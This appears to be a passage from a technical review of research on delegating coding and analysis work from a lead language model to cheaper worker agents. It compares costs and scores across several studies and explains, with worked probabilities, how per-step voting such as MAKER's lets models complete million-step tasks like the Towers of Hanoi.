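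Some of the failures in the second study and the follow-up came from a rule that input names had to match exactly. The unfinished functions often marked unused inputs with a leading underscore, as in "_entries", and the workers often dropped the underscore when they wrote code that used the input. Ordinary calls to the function work either way, but the harness rejected the code before Opus could look at it. After the studies ended, Jain ran the hidden tests on the 36 answers that had failed only for this reason. Nineteen passed, 12 from Qwen3-Coder and seven from Nemotron.

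These 19 answers show that false rejects can be expensive, but accepting them would not have made delegation cheaper than doing the work directly. If Opus had accepted Nemotron's seven correct answers at no further cost, each success would still have cost 83 cents, more than five times the cost without delegation. Other answers failed because they were not in the required format or missed the two-minute deadline, and Opus read and rejected another 13. The harness allowed only one attempt. Jain suggests sending the worker the specific error and letting it try once more, but did not test this.

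The studies are too narrow to give a general failure rate. All 12 of Nemotron's successes came from five of the 15 repositories, so the 45 sessions are not 45 independent tests. Jain also departed from the written protocol by replacing 16 sessions that a subscription limit had stopped before they reached the model, instead of keeping them as failures. Counting them as failures would still leave Opus ahead, with 37 successes out of 45 to Nemotron's 8. Jain worked alone, developed the tasks with AI assistance and has not released the records, so nobody else can check the results. Jain is also developing self-hosted AI systems that may become a product. That interest would favour local workers, but the results went against them.

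Jain cites a counterexample, *Scrouting* by Bhola and colleagues, in which a small model first explored the repository and the system then chose a frontier model to fix the problem. The system solved 159 of 266 tasks, one more than the best single model, at about a fifth of the cost per solved task. Part of that saving presumably came from choosing among the frontier models rather than from the exploration.

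### Planning, coding and testing with cheap workers

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) separates these kinds of work in a larger experiment. It uses ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent receives a program and its documentation and must write a new program that behaves identically. The agent may run the original but may not decompile it or look up its source code. Hidden tests of the new program's behaviour determine the score.

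The lead could start up to five workers, each of which saw only its own brief. Samway and colleagues varied the stage of the job for which the lead was to use them:

- In planning, workers ran the original program and reported how it behaved. The lead combined their reports into a plan, then wrote and tested the code itself.
- In implementation, the lead made the plan, workers wrote parts of the code, and the lead put them together and tested the result.
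- In verification, the lead planned and wrote the program, and workers looked for faults in it.

A fourth version used workers at all three stages. The lead was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the workers were either more copies of Sol or GPT-5.6 Luna, whose input tokens cost a twentieth as much as Sol's and whose output tokens cost about a seventeenth as much. The table gives averages over three runs in which the lead could keep working while its workers were busy. Scores are out of 100.

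| Stage given to workers | Score with Sol workers | Cost per task | Score with Luna workers | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Sol alone) | 57.7 | $0.38 | | |
| Planning | 63.6 | $1.24 | 60.5 | $0.50 |
| Implementation | 59.3 | $0.84 | 56.3 | $0.45 |
| Verification | 59.1 | $1.15 | 58.1 | $0.48 |
| All three | 63.2 | $2.55 | 58.1 | $0.72 |

Planning was the best use of both Sol and Luna workers. Sol planners raised the score by 5.9 points for an extra 86 cents. Luna planners raised it by 2.8 points for an extra 12 cents, which is 47.5% of the gain for 13.9% of the added cost. Luna implementers lowered the score by 1.4 points compared with Sol doing the work itself, and also cost more. That drop is small, but it was almost the same when the lead had to wait for its workers, and the average for each of these setups varied little between runs.

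Every team in the table costs more than Sol alone, so the cheap planners improve the result at low cost but don't save money. Advising Sol to plan, implement and then verify was also a good investment. Without that advice, Sol alone scored 52.1 at 24 cents. The advice added 5.6 points for 14 cents, and Luna planners then added 2.8 points for 12 cents. Replacing the Luna planners with Sol planners added another 3.1 points but cost 74 cents.

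GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle tier, scored 49.6 with the cheaper Luna as planner and 47.1 alone, at about 16 cents per task either way. But Terra's best team with Luna workers scored 51.9, well below the 57.7 that Sol scored alone with the same advice.

Cheap implementers don't always lower the score either. Terra scored about one point higher with Luna implementers than alone, while Luna scored three points lower when leading other copies of itself. A gap in ability between lead and worker therefore can't fully explain the loss in Sol's team.

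### Why more investigators helped and more coders did not

Samway and colleagues also gave Sol a fixed number of Luna workers, from two to 16, and ran each setup once. Increasing the number of planners from two to 16 raised the score by 2.2 points (95% interval 1.0 to 3.5). With implementers and verifiers, the score stopped improving after four workers.

Their records suggest a reason. Each planner ran the original program about seven times, however many planners there were, so the lead received reports based on 109 runs with 16 planners and only 15 with two. Extra implementers added almost no new information, because each ran the original only about once. They split the same plan into smaller pieces, and the average brief shrank from 1,400 to 400 characters. Luna's share of the code edits rose from 54% to 85%, yet after the last report Sol ran the original only five or six times to check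 the combined program, whether the team had two implementers or 16. Implementers almost never wrote to the same file, so conflicting edits were not the problem.

The pattern was similar with extra verifiers. As their number grew, each received a shorter brief and ran the original less often. The lead made the most corrections in response to their reports when there were four of them.

The paper's headline result is that Sol with 16 Luna planners came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. The published figures imply that the team with Luna planners cost about 77 cents per task and was compared with an all-Sol team that delegated all three stages for $2.55. The all-Sol team that delegated only planning scored just as well for $1.24, so the saving against that team is about 38%.

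A lead can also waste the work it delegates. With minimal instructions, Sol's teams scored about six points lower when the lead could keep working alongside its workers than when it had to wait for them. In the runs that Samway and colleagues inspected, the lead often acted on partial results or finished before its workers did. Telling the lead to collect every report before proceeding closed the gap. Two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, delegated readily in a 30-task comparison but scored no higher than they did alone, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained 5.9 points at 2.3 times the cost.

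The best stage to delegate depends on what the agent still has to work out. Samway and colleagues repeated the experiment on Commit0-Lite, in which an agent has to rewrite 16 Python libraries and is given the file layout, the function names and a full set of tests for each. Implementation was the best single stage to delegate in eight of ten setups, and planning was never clearly the best. They attribute this to the starting material, which already provides most of a plan and makes testing easy. The agent is left with many separate functions, which several workers can write at once.

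This explanation is plausible but weakly tested. The experiment covered only 16 tasks, with one run of each setup, and Sol already had perfect scores on 12 of them. The libraries are public, so the models had probably seen them in training. A better test would give agents the same ProgramBench task with and without a ready-made plan.

### Anthropic's advice to use fewer subagents

Anthropic, which sells models that many companies use for delegation, recommends moving many routers, planners and specialised subagents back into the main agent's loop (*Building agents*, October 2026). The main agent then loads the instructions and tools for a particular kind of work only when it needs them. According to the article, this design often gave better results than subagents in several companies' systems, and often with lower costs and less delay. Anthropic attributes some of the unnecessary subagents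 to companies giving each department its own.

The article gives three reasons to keep subagents:

- A growing context measurably harms the main agent's performance.
- Several tasks can run at the same time, each in a fresh context that nobody needs afterwards.
- The main agent has trouble choosing among its tools, or its instructions conflict.

An earlier guide, Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, reports that in Anthropic's tests, systems with several agents typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. The extra tokens went into repeated context, messages between agents and summaries. In one experiment with a separate planner, implementer, tester and reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. But a system that used ten times as many tokens would still cost about half as much as a single agent if nearly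 all of those tokens came from a worker model at a twentieth of the price per token.

The guide recommends dividing work according to the information it requires. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons for the code's design. Two market studies of different regions can go to different agents, and so can two parts of a program with a clearly defined interface. A subagent is suited to lookups that involve more than about 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task. In the guide's example, a customer's order history takes over 2,000 tokens, but only 50 to 100 of them are relevant to the main agent's work.

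Samway and colleagues' planning workers investigated the program's behaviour and reported back, but did not decide how to build it. This is close to the lookup work that Anthropic recommends delegating, so their results need not contradict Anthropic's warning about separate planners. Anthropic has also used cheap models this way. In October 2025, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a Claude Code product manager who said that Haiku 4.5 now ran the subagent that explores a user's code. The manager also described a mode in which Sonnet 4.5 makes the plan and Haiku carries it out. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists sending tasks to cheaper models as a benefit of subagents.

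The two sources differ more on testing. Anthropic considers a separate verifier one of the most reliable uses of a subagent, because it can test a program without knowing how another agent built it. In the ProgramBench trial, Luna verifiers hardly changed the score. They may have declared success after only one or two passing tests, a problem Anthropic describes. Anthropic's comparisons cover a wider range of work than the controlled trial, but they are weaker evidence because Anthropic gives no scores or sample sizes for them.

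Accounting tasks give another reason not to delegate by default. Benchek and colleagues ran eight models in two harnesses, only one of which let them start subagents. The average score was 1.2 points higher in the harness with subagents, but only 0.3 points higher when Grok 4.5 was excluded.

| Model | Share of runs with subagents | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | −0.8 points |
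| Grok 4.5 | 69% | +7.5 points |
| GLM-5.2 | nearly as high as Fable 5's | less than 1 point either way |

Frequent delegation therefore did not go with larger gains. Grok's improvement was the only statistically significant change, and subagents may not have caused it, because the harness with subagents also differed in other ways, such as blocking repeated tool calls and letting several reading operations run at once.

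Delegation did so little partly because most of the three best models' failures were errors of reasoning, which additional agents that read documents can do little to prevent. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 of these failures, and reasoning errors made up between 59% and 79% of each model's total. The models usually found the right documents and then applied the wrong accounting rule or dropped a correct intermediate result.

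### Why Cursor's cheap coders did better

In Cursor's trial, cheap worker models wrote nearly all the code for a database program, which eventually passed every test. This seems to conflict with the losses that Jain and Samway's team found. Several explanations are likely, some much better supported than others.

The published costs show that much of the apparent conflict over savings comes from comparing delegation with different baselines. Cursor saved 74% by replacing Opus workers with Composer workers under the same Opus planner. In Samway and colleagues' team that delegated all three stages, replacing Sol workers with Luna cut the cost by a similar 72%, from $2.55 to $0.72, but the cheaper team still cost almost twice as much as Sol working alone. Jain's results look so unfavourable partly because Jain compared delegation with a single agent that could finish each task for about 15 cents.

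The same reasoning suggests that delegation works better on jobs that are too long for one agent to handle cheaply. In Gu and Lin's Delegent trial, delegation saved more on tasks that took the lead many calls, but nobody varied the length of a job while keeping its other features the same. Task length can't be the only factor, because Delegent also saved money on short tasks. There the worker mostly investigated, whereas Jain's workers wrote the code. Jain also used Opus 5.5 as the lead, and Delegent saved less with that model.

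Worker strength has the best experimental support as an explanation for the difference in quality. When Samway and colleagues replaced Luna implementers with Sol implementers and kept the lead, instructions and tasks the same, the score rose from 56.3 to 59.3. Luna also had trouble with simple coordination. When all agents could message one another, about half of the messages Luna workers tried to send failed, typically because they used the wrong format or named an agent that didn't exist. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is a trillion-parameter model trained for programming, with about ten times as many active parameters as Jain's workers. Its size and training probably helped, but no trial has tested Composer and one of the weaker workers in the same team.

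Cursor's workers may also have had clearer briefs. Its planners had the 835-page manual, which described in detail what the database should do, while the agents on ProgramBench had to discover much of the original program's behaviour by running it. The better results for implementers on Commit0-Lite also suggest that clearer briefs help. This is an inference, because none of these trials compared vague and precise briefs for the same worker on the same job.

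The amount of review is another possible explanation. Cursor's agents worked for hours and could correct earlier mistakes, whereas Jain's workers had one attempt of at most two minutes. In the ProgramBench trial, the lead did not test more when it had more implementers. Nobody varied the lead's review separately, so it is unclear how much a second attempt or a longer final check would have helped, or whether it would have cost more than it saved.

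The tests may also hide a difference in quality. All four of Cursor's main configurations finished with 100% on the test suite, so the final scores could not show whether one program was slightly better than another. ProgramBench scores were far from the maximum, so a difference of one or two points could appear.

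## Can many small checked steps complete a long task?

The more pieces a lead model divides a job into, the more of them have to go right. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single error ruins the job, n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% per step, that is 37% for 1,000 steps and practically zero for a million. To have an even chance of finishing a million steps, a system could make only one error in about 1.4 million.

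The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant, that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. *The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey of agents on long tasks, finds that real agents sometimes do better and sometimes worse than the formula predicts.

### Following a given plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models carry out a plan when they don't have to make one. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained all the necessary knowledge, and the word given in each turn determined the next step.

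All but the two smallest models, which had 4 billion parameters each, were almost perfect in the first turn. Larger models then kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge. Even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have about a 50% chance of completing 69. The first turn is easier because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number. In separate tests, the models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. They had more trouble keeping track of the total while doing both.

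The models also made more mistakes after earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's previous answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy in turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect in turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they also became less accurate when it did. This effect, which the paper calls self-conditioning, can't explain the first mistake in a run, so it doesn't explain the limit of 15 turns. It matters for jobs that can continue after a mistake, because the model is then more likely to make another.

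Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models trained to reason this way. Their accuracy in turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect, and telling models to check their earlier totals had mixed results. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, but this is possible only if the older turns contain nothing it needs.

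Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters could not reliably add more than about six numbers. The table shows how many numbers some reasoning models could add with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Numbers added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would imply about one error in 9,800 steps. At that rate, it would still have practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error.

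These models are from 2025, so the step counts are out of date. Later studies have found related effects in other tasks. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that when seven open-weight models answered science questions after seeing wrong answers, more than 75% of their mistakes repeated one of those answers. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that programming models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did better when they started again than when they saw their own failed program, but the difference disappeared at 7 billion parameters. In the reasoning traces that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examined, the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one.

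A fresh context for each step avoids such effects, but it can't undo what an earlier step has changed. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes a test in which agents deleted a failed step from their history and tried again. They often repeated the failed call, and their success rate did not rise.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave every step its own context and several attempts. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They cite earlier tests in which models that had to write out the whole solution managed five or six disks but failed almost completely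 with more.

Their system, MAKER, makes each move as follows:

1. The harness gives the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model returns one move and the position that results from it. The harness requests at least three such answers.
3. The harness discards any answer that exceeds 750 tokens or has the wrong format, for example because a disk is missing.
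4. Each remaining answer is a vote. The harness requests more until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
5. The winning position goes into the request for the next move.

The strategy alternates between two moves. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move with another disk.

MAKER solved the whole puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason before it answers. Meyerson and colleagues chose it by testing several models on a sample of moves and estimating what the full puzzle would cost with each. Small models made about as few errors per move as some reasoning models. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it never made a mistake, because the puzzle needs over a million calls regardless. An open model with 20 billion parameters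 had the lowest estimated cost, but its hosting service was less reliable.

### Why voting works and what it costs

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. This is the worst case for a given p, since different wrong answers would split the wrong votes. Voting stops when one answer leads by k votes.

If the right answer wins after j wrong votes, it has received j + k votes. Any particular order of these votes has probability p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Exchanging right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^j × (1 − p)^(j+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever the value of j. Every sequence has such a counterpart, so the right answer wins (p/(1 − p))^k times as often as the wrong one, which gives

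success per step = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.9, each additional vote in the required lead makes an error about nine times less likely.

| Required lead | Errors per step | Chance of completing a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 730 | practically zero |
| 6 | 1 in 531,000 | 15% |
| 7 | 1 in 4.8 million | 81% |
| 8 | 1 in 43 million | 98% |

A model that is wrong on one move in ten could therefore complete a million moves if its errors were independent. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was far lower, on the order of one in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough.

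On average, each vote increases the right answer's lead by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Reaching a lead of k therefore takes about k/(2p − 1) votes, which is ten for p = 0.9 and k = 8. For a billion steps instead of a million, a lead of 11 gives a 97% chance of success and takes about 14 votes per step, so a job with 1,000 times as many steps takes about 1,400 times as many votes. In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps n, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to n × ln n.

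The calculation depends on keeping each step small. If one call makes m moves, all of them must be right for the answer to count as a correct vote. If each move has probability p of being right, the formula in Meyerson and colleagues multiplies the cost by 1/p^(m−1). With p = 0.9, the cost is multiplied by 2.6 for ten moves per call and by about 34,000 for 100.

An external check can replace many of the votes. Suppose a check passes every right answer and one wrong answer in 1,000. With p = 0.9, about one accepted answer in 9,000 is then wrong, which gives an 89% chance of finishing 1,000 steps but almost no chance of finishing a million. If the harness also requires a lead of two votes among the accepted answers, the error rate falls to one in 81 million, and the chance of finishing a million steps rises to 99%. This takes about 2.2 calls per step instead of ten, not counting the checks.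 It works only if the check doesn't keep passing the same wrong answer.

### Steps on which the votes share an error

In a trial, GPT-4.1-mini attempted 10,000 random moves twice, and no single move was wrong both times. In the full run, however, one move needed 18 rounds of voting because the model repeatedly misread which disk was on top of a peg. The first two votes were also both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding long and malformed answers reduced the number of these cases, and Meyerson and colleagues consider that reduction more important than the small improvement in average accuracy.

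If the model is wrong more than half the time on a particular step and always makes the same mistake, voting lowers accuracy on that step. For example, if the model is right 45% of the time, the right answer wins 35% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and 17% when it needs a lead of eight. A single such step can stop the whole job, even if the model's average accuracy is high.

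In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of coloured pieces swap places. They also supplied the strategy and made a separate call for each move. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle, with their method, LEAD, in the last column.

| Pieces per colour | Moves | One answer per move | Voting with a lead of three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
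| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Voting succeeded every time with 14 pieces, never with 15 and nearly always with 16. The outcome depended less on the number of moves than on whether the model reached a position it consistently got wrong. A method that completed a million moves in one puzzle can therefore fail within 255 moves in another.

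In LEAD, when the model's first answers for a move disagree, the harness has it predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then counts votes for the current move. Looking ahead slightly lowered o4-mini's accuracy on easy moves but raised it on the hardest ones. With 16 pieces, LEAD used 5.6 times as many tokens as voting alone and gained only four percentage points, so it is worth using mainly where voting fails.

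The comparison may underestimate MAKER because the voting method it used left out one of MAKER's checks. On the hardest moves that Pushkin and Abbé describe, o4-mini tended to drop a piece from a long row of one colour, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. A short program that counts the pieces would reject these answers, and MAKER makes the equivalent check on the disks. Pushkin and Abbé say it is unclear how many systematic errors such filters would catch. These filters would not catch a wrong move that has the right format.

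Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so votes from several models might be more independent than repeated votes from one. *SoK* (2026), a paper on economic infrastructure for AI agents, shows how much even weak dependence can matter. If the errors of n voters have a correlation of ρ, their votes are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, this never exceeds ten, however many vote. In the worst case, a majority is wrong at least ρ times as often as a single voter. If each voter is wrong 10% of the time and ρ is only 0.01, one decision in 1,000 can remain wrong, which again gives a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps.

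### How errors spread in teams

Agents in ordinary teams do larger and more varied pieces of work than single moves, and they often pass on summaries instead of the full current state. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models and giving teams and single agents similar computing budgets.

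In an independent team, agents work separately and the harness joins their results without comparing them. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss their findings. In a centralised team, a lead agent directs the others and combines their work. A hybrid team has a lead but also lets the other agents communicate directly. The table gives each team's error amplification, which measures the extra work that coordination failures cause and is 1 for a single agent. The other columns show the change in average score relative to a single agent.

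| Team | Error amplification | Financial analysis | Crafting in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | +57% | −70% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | +75% | −42% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | +73% | −39% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | +81% | −50% |

Kim and colleagues estimated the figure of 17.2 from the tokens in the agents' records, and it does not mean that independent teams produced 17 times as many wrong results. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. After the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification no longer had a statistically significant relation to performance. Centralised teams had the lowest amplification but did worse at crafting than two of the other kinds of team. The independent teams did not vote, so their poor results are not evidence against MAKER's method.

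The type of task mattered more. In financial analysis, different agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. Crafting an item usually took a single agent a few moves, each of which depended on the last. A centralised team might have one agent look up the recipe and another check the available materials, although the agent that did the crafting could see both. This coordination used part of the computing budget.

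The Towers of Hanoi is also strictly sequential, yet dividing it worked. One likely reason is that the position of 20 disks fits into a few lines, so every call includes all the information it needs. A lead model can rarely describe the situation so completely when it hands a worker part of a large program. MAKER also had no fixed budget and could make at least three calls for every move.

### Who finds the steps?

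The Towers of Hanoi has a known strategy and clear steps, and a few lines of ordinary code can solve it. Meyerson and colleagues chose it to test whether models can carry out many steps, and they leave open how to find the steps in other tasks. They made a first attempt at this with multiplication. Agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, other agents voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on the parts. With enough votes, the system always multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly, and it was right about 95% of the time with six-digit numbers. Models can therefore find some steps themselves, at least in a task with clear rules and a single right answer.

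Voting is less suited to choosing a direction for a longer project. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested whether models pick the better of several ways to continue a long task, and found they were less accurate when the consequences appeared later. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting changed GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by −0.2 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by +2.2. The evidence needed to choose seems to appear only in the later work, so more votes at the start would probably not help much either. Choosing the wrong direction may be a common mistake, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 40 of 95 failed runs to a decision.

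Correct steps can still lead to a wrong result if they start from a wrong assumption. For example, an agent may choose the wrong column in a table and then do every calculation correctly. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how such early mistakes persist because later steps reuse the faulty information. A check that compares each step only with the one before it would pass all of these later steps.

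Real tasks can be more forgiving than the puzzles, because an agent can often repair a mistake before it finishes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that models trained to reason recovered from reasoning errors on step-by-step problems two to three times as often as ordinary models, though less often on one logic benchmark. Mistakes become harder to repair as tasks get longer. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models judged the steps of other agents' runs. In the longest quarter of the runs, they were 4 to 13 points less accurate at judging individual steps and 11 to 22 points less accurate at finding the first error. A lead model that waits until the end to check its workers' results may therefore notice an error but be unable to tell which step to redo.
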